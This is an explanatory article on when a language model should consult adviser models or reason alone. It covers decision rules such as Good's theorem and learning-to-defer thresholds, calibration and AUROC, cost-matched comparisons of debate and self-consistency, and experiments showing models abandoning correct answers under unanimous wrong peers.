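# When an AI model should consult other models and when it should reason alone

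## What does it mean for one model to consult another?

A language model consults other models when it reads their advice before choosing its final answer. The model that gives the final answer is the deciding model, and the models it can consult are its advisers. Developers use consultation because models have different strengths and a second opinion can catch a mistake. But advice takes computing time, and some of it is wrong. If the deciding model drops correct answers after reading bad advice, it can end up less accurate than it would have been alone.

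In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, why an ice cube melts in someone's hand. It answered correctly that heat moves from the hand to the ice. Hu then told it that three peers had all chosen the reverse, without giving their reasons, and the model switched to their answer. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one after hearing advice is called a harmful revision, and changing a wrong answer to a correct one is a beneficial revision.

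### Three decisions

Hu's model could not choose whether to receive input from its peers. In a working system, the model or the software around it has to decide whether to consult other models, which ones to trust, and whether to change the answer. Any one of these decisions can be wrong even when the others are right, and many experiments study only one of them.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) examines whether models choose to ask for help. Each prompt states how accurate an expert is and how many points the model loses by consulting it, and the model either answers the question or asks. If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking loses a tenth of a point, a model should ask only when it estimates its own chance of being right at below 70%, if the goal is to maximize its expected score. This calculation doesn't depend on the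 content of the advice. According to the title, models asked even when doing so was certain to lose them points.

Knowing which adviser to believe is a different skill. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) gave a deciding model a running record of how reliable each of its six advisers had been, and used the record to steer the model's attention towards the better ones. Such a record is little use when even the best adviser is wrong. When nearly all the advisers' responses were replaced with misleading advice, meaning fluent and relevant text that points to a wrong answer, Qwen3-14B scored 54.7% on a set of harder tasks if it had to consult on every question, compared with 66.5% alone and 68.6% if it could decline to consult.

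In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) study how a model changes its answer when it has no choice about consulting others. The model answers alone, reads the answers of six simulated peers and answers again, and the researchers count harmful and beneficial revisions separately. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) examines reversals of yes-or-no answers when experts disagree. Depending on the condition, a GPT-5.6 model reversed between 9% and 23% of its initial "yes" answers but never more than 4% of its initial "no" answers, a difference that a single overall revision rate can hide.

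Models can also err by ignoring the advice they receive. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) describes a controller that decides when a cheaper model consults a stronger one. Once the controller was in use, ignored advice became the most common cause of the remaining failures on a set of software-repair tasks.

### Consultation and its neighbours

When one model consults another, it still makes the decision itself. In the system that Sowietzki and colleagues tested, the adviser reads the task and the work so far and recommends next steps, while the cheaper model keeps doing the reasoning, using the tools and submitting the result. In deferral, another model takes over the question or the next action, and its answer is final. STEER, for example, passes individual reasoning steps between a smaller and a larger model based on confidence estimates that it computes from output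 probabilities.

Routing and cascades are ways of organising deferral. A router picks a model before any work starts. RouteLLM, for example, chooses between a stronger and a weaker model for each request. A cascade tries a cheaper model first and uses a stronger one only if the result looks doubtful. In AutoMix, the smaller model answers and checks its own answer, and the system then either accepts the answer or sends the request to a larger model.

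Voting collects several answers and takes the most common one, and no voter sees the others' answers. When Feng and colleagues had their six advisers vote on the harder tasks, without any planted errors, the vote got 64.1% right, slightly less than Qwen3-14B alone. Debate lets the participants read each other's answers and revise their own. In the basic version tested in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), three copies of a model answer independently. Each copy then reads what the other two wrote and keeps or changes its answer, and after three rounds a majority vote decides the result.

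*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes voting from debate by whether any call to a model reads the output of a separate line of work. No call does in voting, but at least one does in debate and consultation, where any effect of the advice, good or bad, has to come through that reading.

### What to compare consultation with

The natural baseline is unaided accuracy, or how often the deciding model is right when it reasons alone. On the harder tasks of Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.5% alone to 69.8% after it read its advisers' answers. When half of those answers were misleading, it fell to 60.4%. The fall is easy to interpret because the model used more computation and did worse. The gain is harder to attribute to the advice, because the model drew on six other models when it consulted but had only a single attempt when it worked alone.

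A model working alone can improve on a single attempt by answering the same question many times and choosing its most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method. A prompt asks the model to reason step by step, and random sampling makes its solutions vary.

A model can sometimes improve its accuracy without an adviser by taking a majority vote over its own attempts. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one in 60% of its attempts. A majority of five independent attempts is then right about 68% of the time. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, the same vote is right only about 32% of the time, because voting favours whichever answer the model is already more likely to give.

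It is also cheap next to a discussion. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, a debate among K agents over T rounds takes about KT calls to a model, and from the second round on each agent must also read what its peers wrote. Counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), one debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, the rest being its prompt. The formula assumes that agents read only the messages of the previous round. With three agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the result is 9 + 6 = 15 samples. A comparison between that debate and one attempt therefore mixes up the effect of talking with the effect of fifteen times the computing.

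A communicating system and its baseline can rarely use exactly the same amount of computing, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for comparing them when they don't. We can credit a gain to communication only if the baseline used at least as much computing as the communicating system. We can rule out a gain if a baseline did equally well or better without using more computing.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether debate helps. The table below compares a single attempt, self-consistency and debate in three sets of results. One set comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which favours multi-agent methods.

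| Results | One attempt | Vote among own samples | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pairings of model and test, from a study by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed | 67.0% | 74.7% (5 samples) | 71.5% (5 agents, 2 rounds) |
| 23 small open models, average of four tasks, from Ferreira and colleagues | 80.4% | 84.8% (9 samples) | 84.4% (3 agents, 3 rounds) |
| Llama 3.1 70B on the MMLU-Pro knowledge and reasoning test, from Wunderlich and colleagues | 64.3% | 68.7% (10 samples) | 70.0% (4 agents, 2 rounds) |

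Debate beats one attempt in every row. In the data from Choi and colleagues, however, the five votes are the answers that the debaters gave before debating, so the discussion took extra computation and lowered the score by about three points. Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of generated answers, but debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the debaters also read each other's answers. They chose small models because the strongest ones leave too little room for improvement on these tests.

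Wunderlich and colleagues compared methods at similar computing time. Debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents, in which several models propose solutions and another merges them, scored 2.7 points higher. Each score is based on 1,000 questions and has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so debate's lead could be chance. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, which used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than self-consistency at equal token cost. The ranking evidently depends on the model and the set-up. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found almost no difference between debate and self-consistency. Across six token budgets, debate scored between 0.4 points lower and 0.7 points higher.

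A model can also use extra computing to write one longer answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) raised the output limit for single models to ten times the usual and told them to work carefully and check the result. On hard knowledge questions, a Qwen model working alone reached 66.7% with about 600 tokens, while debate reached 60.7% with over 17,000. On hard arithmetic problems, debate scored higher, 58.8% to 43.5%. A fair test of consultation should therefore let the lone model use its computing budget in more than one way.

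Self-consistency cannot replace every adviser, because repeated samples from one model share its blind spots, and voting among them cannot supply a fact the model lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion has a similar limit. If all participants start from the same evidence, exchanging messages adds no information about the answer, although the extra computation may still help. Advisers can help most when they have something the deciding model does not, such as a document it has not read.

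Averages also hide differences between questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting on many questions and lost on many others, so it came out only slightly ahead overall. A system that could predict which method would work better on each question would do better than either method alone.

### Calibration and AUROC

A model needs self-knowledge to decide, question by question, whether to consult another model. Self-knowledge here means having signals, such as stated confidence, that separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers commonly grade these signals by calibration and AUROC.

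Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 90 right, it is well calibrated at that level. If it gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Feng and colleagues check their system's calibration by grouping questions for which it estimates a similar chance of success and measuring how many the model gets right in each group. The average gap between estimated and actual success rates, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, this error was 0.08 for five independent samples and 0.27 for debate. Agreement after debate was a poor reason for confidence, because the debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for the independent samples.

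AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

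A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the model in this example halved every confidence, its stated probabilities would change, but its ranking of answers and its AUROC would stay the same. Conversely, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, yet its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. A system that can get advice on only a fixed number of answers, say the ten it is least confident about out of a hundred, needs only the ranking, but it needs calibration if it has to compare its own chance of being right with an adviser's. Across six families of models, Hu measured AUROCs for self-knowledge between 0.64 and 0.89. At 0.64, the wrong answer gets the better score in about 36 of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

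### Systems that already do this

Developers can buy consultation as a product feature. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) recommends letting a cheaper Claude model do the work and ask a stronger one about hard decisions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the working model calls the adviser like any other tool but writes no question. Anthropic's server sends the adviser the full transcript and returns only the text of the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, and the working model then carries on. Developers pay for the adviser's tokens at the adviser's higher rate and can limit the number of calls.

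In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user picks the adviser model, which must rank at least as high as the main model. Claude decides when to consult it, and no setting forces or caps the calls. According to Anthropic, Claude generally follows the advice but departs from it when its own evidence contradicts a specific claim, such as when a recommended step fails.

The adviser can come from a different company than the model it advises. Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, offers an advisor feature that accepts any model its framework supports. In an example from its documentation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plans a database migration and can consult Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 once.

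Anthropic recommends its tool for long tasks in which most steps are routine but a good plan matters a lot. It says the tool is less suited to single questions, because there is nothing to plan. Most of the experiments above use single questions, so their accuracy figures may not apply to agents working on long tasks.

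## When is advice worth having?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner who can look at free evidence, such as advice, before making a choice should expect to do at least as well by looking as by choosing straight away. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. But language models often become less accurate after reading advice, so at least one of the assumptions of Good's theorem must not hold for them.

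### Good's theorem and its assumptions

Good's reasoner is Bayesian, meaning it gives each possibility a probability and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when it learns something. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If only giving the right answer matters, expected utility is the probability of being right.

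Suppose the reasoner can hear advice before choosing. Let P(e) be the probability that the advice turns out to be e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of option a after hearing e. The proof compares two quantities:

Choosing now: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) EU(a | e)

Hearing the advice first: Σ P(e) × the maximum over a of EU(a | e)

A reasoner that chooses now must pick one option without knowing what the advice would be. A reasoner that hears the advice first can pick a different option for each possible piece of advice, and can always pick the option it would have chosen without any. The expected value of choosing after advice is therefore never lower. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes this as comparing the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is positive only if some possible advice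 would change the choice. The advice doesn't have to settle the question. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, first published in 1989, Graves (2022) extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain.

Good's result covers only evidence whose cost is negligible. Consulting another model costs money for tokens and means waiting for a reply, so a small expected gain may not be worth it.

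The proof uses the reasoner's own probabilities, so the theorem guarantees only that the reasoner expects to do no worse with advice. The reasoner's actual accuracy can still fall if it misjudges the adviser's reliability.

The reasoner must also be able to ignore bad advice. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the reasoner knows in advance that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. In one of his examples, a prisoner expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has no reason to want the experiment. A language model that tends to adopt its peers' answers, like the one in Hu's ice-cube test, has a milder form of the same problem.

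Looking at the evidence must not change the situation either. Skyrms recalls a film scene in which a man checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Schwarz describes a reader who spoils a crime novel by learning who the villain is before choosing between it and a biography. This assumption is usually safe for a question with a fixed right answer, because reading advice doesn't change which answer is right.

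### A worked example

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. The deciding model is 70% sure of A, and it is right on 70% of questions like this one. An adviser also answers, and its errors are independent of the model's.

If a model is 70% sure of A and an adviser that is 60% reliable picks B, A is still more likely to be right. The probability that A is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, while the probability that B is right and the adviser is too is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The model should now be about 61% sure of A. It would choose A whichever answer the adviser gave, so the advice can't improve its accuracy.

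If the adviser is 80% reliable and picks B, the same calculation gives 0.14 for A and 0.24 for B, so the model should switch to B. With an adviser this reliable, the model always ends up with the adviser's answer, and its accuracy rises to 80%.

Advice can make a model less accurate if the model misjudges the adviser. If a model that is 70% accurate alone believes that its adviser is 80% reliable, it switches to the adviser's answer whenever they disagree. If the adviser is actually 40% reliable, the model's accuracy falls to 40%.

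| Adviser's true reliability | What the model believes | After a disagreement, the model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | keeps its answer | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | switches | 70% | 80% |
| 40% | 80% | switches | 70% | 40% |

Overestimating an adviser is harmless if the model still makes the right decision. If the adviser in the last row were right 75% of the time, the model would still have overestimated it, but switching would raise the model's accuracy by five points.

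Experience doesn't necessarily correct a false belief that an expert is always right. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners that chose among 20 actions and could learn from an expert's choices. The expert picked the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In the setting where the expert's choices were informative, a learner that assumed the expert was always right kept making poor choices. A learner that allowed for the expert's mistakes found that its own data were more useful than the expert's choices.

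A model can also lose accuracy by being wrong about whether its advisers' errors are independent. Suppose it consults three advisers, each 60% reliable, whose errors are independent. If the model picks A and all three pick B, the probabilities are 0.045 for A and 0.065 for B, so the model should switch, although one such adviser would not be enough to justify switching. Switching only when all three disagree with it raises its accuracy to 72%. But if the three advisers are copies that always give the same answer, they provide no more information than one. A model that believes they are independent will switch whenever they disagree with it, and its accuracy will fall to 60%.

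The example also assumes that the model is equally sure of every answer. Suppose instead that it is 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest, and that these figures are accurate. Its unaided accuracy is still 70%. The single adviser with 60% reliability is now useful, because the model can raise its accuracy to 75% by following the adviser only on the uncertain questions. Whether an adviser is worth asking therefore depends on the question as well as on the two models' average accuracy.

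### When to hand a question over

The field of learning to defer studies systems that either answer a question or pass it to an expert, which may be a person or another model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, to make as few errors as possible, such a system should hand over a question when the expert is at least as likely as the system to answer it correctly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives the rule for several experts, in which the system compares its best answer's chance of being right with that of the best expert for that question.

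Deferring to a second model usually takes extra resources. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues represent this as a fixed penalty c in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). They show that a system should defer only when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than c. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) considers systems that can also obtain extra information for the expert they defer to, at a further penalty. An expert that would be a poor choice without the information can become the best choice if the information improves its answers by more than that penalty.

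Many systems use a simpler rule and defer whenever the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the optimal rule if the second model is equally reliable on every question, but it can do much worse if the second model is a specialist. Suppose half the questions are about history and half about chemistry. The first model gets 50% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry questions right, while the second gets 30% and 95%. Deferring on low confidence sends the history questions to the second model and keeps the chemistry questions, for an overall accuracy of 50%. The optimal rule does the opposite and reaches 72.5%. Deferring on low confidence also wastes money on questions that neither model can answer.

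If developers can still train the first model, they can get better results by training it to complement the second. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier that can't learn two groups of cases at once and does poorly on both when trained on everything. If its developers know that an expert handles one group well, they can train the classifier on the other.

The rule depends on the expert's current reliability, which may differ from its average. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) extends the rule to experts whose performance changes over time, such as a radiologist who tires during a shift. In the paper's setting, the system finds out whether the expert was right only on the inputs it hands to the expert, so if it stops asking, it can't find out whether the expert has improved.

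A model can correct an adviser's answer before using it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may not be worth adopting unchanged, but it becomes useful once someone subtracts the error. The paper's system learns such corrections while it decides which answers to buy. On four streams of test data, its total cost, counting both prediction errors and fees, was lower than that of seven methods that adopted answers unchanged. Early on, though, the system hasn't yet learned how to correct each adviser, so it can underrate a useful one and may stop consulting it too soon.

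The experiments use numerical forecasts, where a consistent error is easy to subtract. Written advice is harder to correct, and a language model may misuse it even when it is good.

### When to consult and decide for oneself

Feng and colleagues include the deciding model's imperfect use of advice in their rule. It has four quantities:

- κ (kappa) is the deciding model's chance of being right on this question if it works alone.
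- T is the estimated reliability of the most reliable adviser on this question, from 0 to 1.
- ρ (rho) is the deciding model's chance of being right after consultation when T is 1. It shows how well the model uses good advice.
- δ (delta) is how far consultation lowers the model's chance of being right below κ when T is 0.

Feng and colleagues assume that accuracy after consultation moves in a straight line between the two extremes, from κ − δ when T is 0 to ρ when T is 1. Subtracting κ gives the expected gain from consulting:

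gain = T(ρ − κ) − (1 − T)δ

The first term is what the model stands to gain from good advice and the second is what it stands to lose from bad advice. If ρ is above κ and δ is above zero, the gain is positive when T exceeds the threshold

T* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

The table below shows how the threshold changes as the deciding model gets better, with ρ = 0.85 and δ = 0.2. A loss of 0.2 is plausible, since Qwen3-14B scored about 16 points lower on the harder tasks after reading advice that was nearly all misleading than it did alone.

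| Unaided chance of being right (κ) | Threshold (T*) | Gain from consulting when T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | +11.5 points |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | +4.5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −2.5 points |

The same adviser is well worth asking in the first row and harmful in the last. As κ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the possible gain from good advice shrinks from 25 points to 5, while the possible loss from bad advice stays at 20. Once κ reaches 0.85, even a perfect adviser offers no gain.

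Other values of ρ and δ lead to simpler rules. If bad advice does no harm and good advice helps, the model should always consult. If bad advice hurts and the model does worse even with good advice than alone, it should never consult. The formula also allows an odd case in which δ is negative and ρ is below κ, so the model should consult only when its advisers seem unreliable. Such estimates would be a reason to check the data before following the rule.

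Feng and colleagues' system, BaRe-Mem, estimates all four quantities from earlier questions with known answers, and consultation tended to help most where the formula predicted the largest gains. The estimates don't have to be exact. Feng and colleagues show that a system gets the full benefit of choosing between consulting and working alone as long as it picks the more accurate mode for every question. When it picks the wrong one, it loses the difference in accuracy between the two, which is small on close calls.

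A rule for when to seek advice can recommend harmful advice if it ignores the right answers that advice would spoil. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) has an agent ask for support when the probability that support will improve its output is high enough. The aim is to make few requests while rarely missing a case where support would have helped. For questions with a checkable answer, the paper counts support as helpful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but it doesn't subtract the cases where support turns a right answer into a wrong one. An adviser that corrected 20% of a model's answers and spoiled 25% would score 0.20 on this measure but lower accuracy by five percentage points. The omission matters little in one of the paper's applications, where the support is a database query that almost always returns the right result, but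 it matters a good deal when the support is another language model.

### How far to trust the straight line

The straight line has a basis in the rules of probability. If T really is the probability that the best adviser's answer is right, the deciding model's accuracy after consultation is T times its accuracy when that answer is right, plus (1 − T) times its accuracy when that answer is wrong. The line is exact if those two accuracies don't depend on T.

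Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with misleading ones. The deciding model consulted the advisers on every question and had no record of their reliability. On average, the results fit a line fairly well. The table shows accuracy on the harder tasks.

| Deciding model | Alone | No answers replaced | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.5% | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
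| Phi-4 | 63.4% | 65.8% | 62.4% | 57.9% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

Each time another quarter of the answers was replaced with misleading ones, accuracy fell by between 3 and 6 points. A straight line between the first two measurements suggests that both models stopped benefiting from consultation once slightly under a fifth of the answers had been replaced. This is only a rough test, because the share of misleading answers isn't the same as T, and average accuracy can fall in a straight line even when accuracy on individual questions doesn't.

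The line should fail in several situations, including when the deciding model is good at discounting weak advice. In the two-option example, an ideal reasoner's accuracy stays at 70% until the adviser's reliability passes 70%, then rises. A straight line from 70% accuracy with a coin-flipping adviser to 100% with a perfect one would give 82% for an adviser with 70% reliability, when the true figure is still 70%. Following the formula with such a model would lead to consultations that do no harm but waste money.

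The formula also uses the same ρ and δ for easy and hard questions. If a model has a 10% chance of being right alone and δ is 0.2, its predicted accuracy after bad advice is −10%, which is impossible. If a model is right 95% of the time alone, the formula predicts that good advice would lower its accuracy to 85%. In practice good advice would mostly confirm its answers, so a strong model that followed the formula would probably consult too rarely.

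Using only the most reliable adviser creates two more problems. First, T is the same whether the other five advisers are good or misleading, although the deciding model reads all of their answers. Second, the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If six advisers are each 60% reliable and each estimate is typically off by 10 points, the highest estimate will average about 73%. With ρ = 0.85, δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.75, the threshold is 67%, so the model would usually consult when it shouldn't. Fitting ρ and δ to the same inflated estimates can correct part of this error.

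### Adding cost and timing

The formula leaves out the resources that advice uses, and it assumes the model decides only once, before reading anything. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a smaller model that can hand its task to a stronger one at any point while writing an answer. Handing off a task is deferral rather than advice, but both raise the same questions about resources and timing.

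Let b be the smaller model's current estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right, and q the stronger model's chance of being right. A wrong final answer costs L and handing over costs γ. The answer takes N steps, of which the smaller model has completed n, and each step costs s. (Shaikh writes T for N and κ for s, letters that mean something else in the formula of Feng and colleagues.) The expected costs from this point on are:

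Handing over now: γ + (1 − q)L

Finishing alone: (N − n)s + (1 − b)L

Handing over is cheaper when b is below

q − γ/L + (N − n)s/L

The model should hand over more readily when the stronger model is reliable, when errors are serious and when it has a lot of its own work left. When it has none left, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule with c = γ/L. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1 and the penalty for each of the 40 steps is 0.002, so the threshold falls from 0.828 after the first step to 0.75 at the end.

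This threshold leaves out a third option, which is to write a little more and then decide. Suppose the model's confidence b is 0.6, and one more step will move it to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. Handing over now has an expected loss of 0.25. If the model waits, it can keep its answer when b rises, with an expected loss of 0.1, and hand over when b falls, with an expected loss of 0.25. The average is 0.175, or 0.177 including the extra step. Waiting is therefore better, even though the model's expected confidence after the step is still 0.6. Good's theorem explains why: the extra step provides evidence that could change the decision, which makes it worth the small added loss.

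The best policy compares handing over with waiting at every step. Shaikh computes it by working backwards from the last step, and proves that it always hands over when b is below a threshold, which can rise or fall between steps. In the simulation, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final step, when it jumps to 0.75, so the model should hand over early only if it is almost certain to fail. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, because handing over carried a smaller penalty than continuing to write.

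| Policy in the simulation | Accuracy | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Stronger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Simple threshold, no value on waiting | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Best policy, with waiting | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The simple threshold hands over 68% of questions, most of them after a single step, while the best policy hands over 40%. A well-chosen constant threshold does almost as well as the best policy. The combined systems beat the stronger model partly because the simulation gives that model a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, however hard. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the advantage would be smaller.

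### The price of misjudging oneself

All of these policies rely on b, which the model has to estimate. Shaikh proves a limit on the damage that errors in the estimate can do when the model uses the simple threshold to choose between handing over and finishing alone:

excess cost ≤ L × the average error in b

Here the error is the distance between the model's estimate and the best estimate that anyone could make from the same signals. If the error averages 0.05, it adds an expected loss of at most 5% of the loss from a wrong answer. This is because an error changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the two estimates. The best estimate is then close to the threshold, where the two choices have nearly the same expected loss.

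The limit doesn't hold for every threshold. In Shaikh's example, the threshold is 0.5 when it should be 0.75. The correct value of b is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51, so the error is only 0.02, but the excess cost is 0.26. The limit also assumes that q is known. If the model overestimates the stronger model's reliability by 10 points, its threshold will be 10 points too high, however well it judges itself.

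A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which tasks to hand over, so good calibration alone isn't enough to keep the error small. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The score is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

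Confident errors are the most damaging. Shaikh changed the simulation so that 30% of the smaller model's failures produced the same signals as its successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over fewer tasks (37% instead of 47%) even though it needed more help. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The proof doesn't establish that, since it shows only that the damage from poor estimates is limited. In the simulation, replacing the simple threshold with the best policy raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut computing costs by 14% without any change to the estimates.

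### A small test on code

Shaikh published three predictions before testing them on real models. The Bayesian policy should get more accuracy for the same cost than systems that choose a model before work starts or after the smaller model finishes. The estimate b should get better at separating successes from failures as the answer grows. The policy's advantage should shrink as its calibration worsens.

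The test used 257 short Python tasks, with answers checked by unit tests. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, solved 62.3% of them, and the 7B version solved 80.9%. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. Judging by the totals, it also failed about six that the smaller one had solved, so handing it every task would also have lost some correct answers.

Shaikh estimated b from running averages of three signals in the smaller model's output probabilities. The system handed a task to the larger model as soon as b fell below a fixed threshold. At about 75% accuracy, it generated 30% fewer tokens than a system that let the smaller model finish before deciding. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Its total was slightly below what the smaller model generates alone, because stopping failed attempts early saved slightly more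 tokens than the larger model added. However, the larger model has more than four times as many parameters, so counting its tokens equally understates the computation used.

The second prediction also held. The AUROC of b rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Asking early could save the most money, but a system that does so must rely on its estimate when it is least reliable.

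Shaikh didn't test the third prediction, and the evidence for the first is incomplete because the test didn't include systems that choose a model before the work starts. Because the threshold was constant, the experiment also doesn't measure how much a real model would gain from the full policy with waiting.

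## Why do models give up correct answers when others disagree?

Bad advice doesn't harm Good's ideal reasoner, because it gives the advice only the weight it deserves. Language models often give bad advice far more weight than it deserves. When several peers all give the same wrong answer, many models drop a right answer that they had found alone. Psychologists call this conformity, and in 1951 Solomon Asch showed that people often do it too when a unanimous group contradicts their correct judgment.

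Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. Their benchmark, BenchForm, separately measures how models respond to right and wrong peers. They found that models conform more when the majority is larger. Qu and colleagues then tested in one experiment whether peers correct models' wrong answers as easily as they lead models to abandon right ones.

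### Six peers who agree

Qu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, which ranged from logic puzzles to common misconceptions. Each model answered a question, then read the answers of six simulated peers with its own first answer still in the conversation. Each peer's answer was a single line, such as "I go with (B)". In one condition all six peers picked the right answer, in another all six picked the same wrong answer, and in the mixed condition three picked the right answer and the other three each picked a different wrong one.

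Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The models they tested gave up 15.6% of their right answers with mixed peers and 62.9% when all six peers were wrong. The share of initially wrong answers they corrected rose much less, from 32.7% with mixed peers to 51.5% when all six peers were right.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of baseline. With mixed peers, the right answer has three votes and each wrong answer has one, which already makes harmful revisions less common and beneficial revisions more common. Without the baseline, the two rates are much closer, at 62.9% and 51.5%. Some revisions also have little to do with what the peers think, since the models still changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure.

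Models varied widely around the average. Qwen2.5-7B adopted almost any unanimous answer, right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer. Mistral-7B gave up 51.7% of its right answers even when its peers' answers were mixed and the right answer had the most votes.

Qu and colleagues offer two reasons why correct peers helped models less than incorrect peers hurt them. First, the peers gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt itself but not to help it solve a problem it had failed. Second, a revision can help only on questions the model first got wrong and hurt only on questions it first got right, so the questions where it could help were probably harder.

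Wrong peers also made existing errors more alike. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to match it. A later vote count could then make it look as if several models had found the same answer independently.

### How reliable must the peers be?

The two revision rates show how reliable a unanimous group must be before reading its answer pays off. Let A be the model's unaided accuracy and U the chance that the group is right when it is unanimous. Let H be the rate of harmful revision when the group is wrong and B the rate of beneficial revision when it is right. The expected change in accuracy is

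U(1 − A)B − (1 − U)AH

The first term counts the wrong answers that the group corrects, and the second counts the right answers that it spoils. The formula assumes independence, meaning that the group is equally likely to be right on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. It also assumes that a model keeps a right answer when everyone agrees with it, and that it never finds the right answer when everyone is wrong. The change is zero when

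U = AH / (AH + (1 − A)B)

With the average rates from Qu and colleagues, a model that is right 70% of the time gains from consulting a unanimous group only if the group is right more than 74% of the time. If the group is right only 60% of the time, consulting it lowers the model's accuracy to about 62%. A model that is right 90% of the time gains only if the group is right more than 92% of the time.

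| Model | Right answers lost to six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by six right peers | Break-even if 70% accurate alone | Break-even if 90% accurate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 76% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 78% | 93% |
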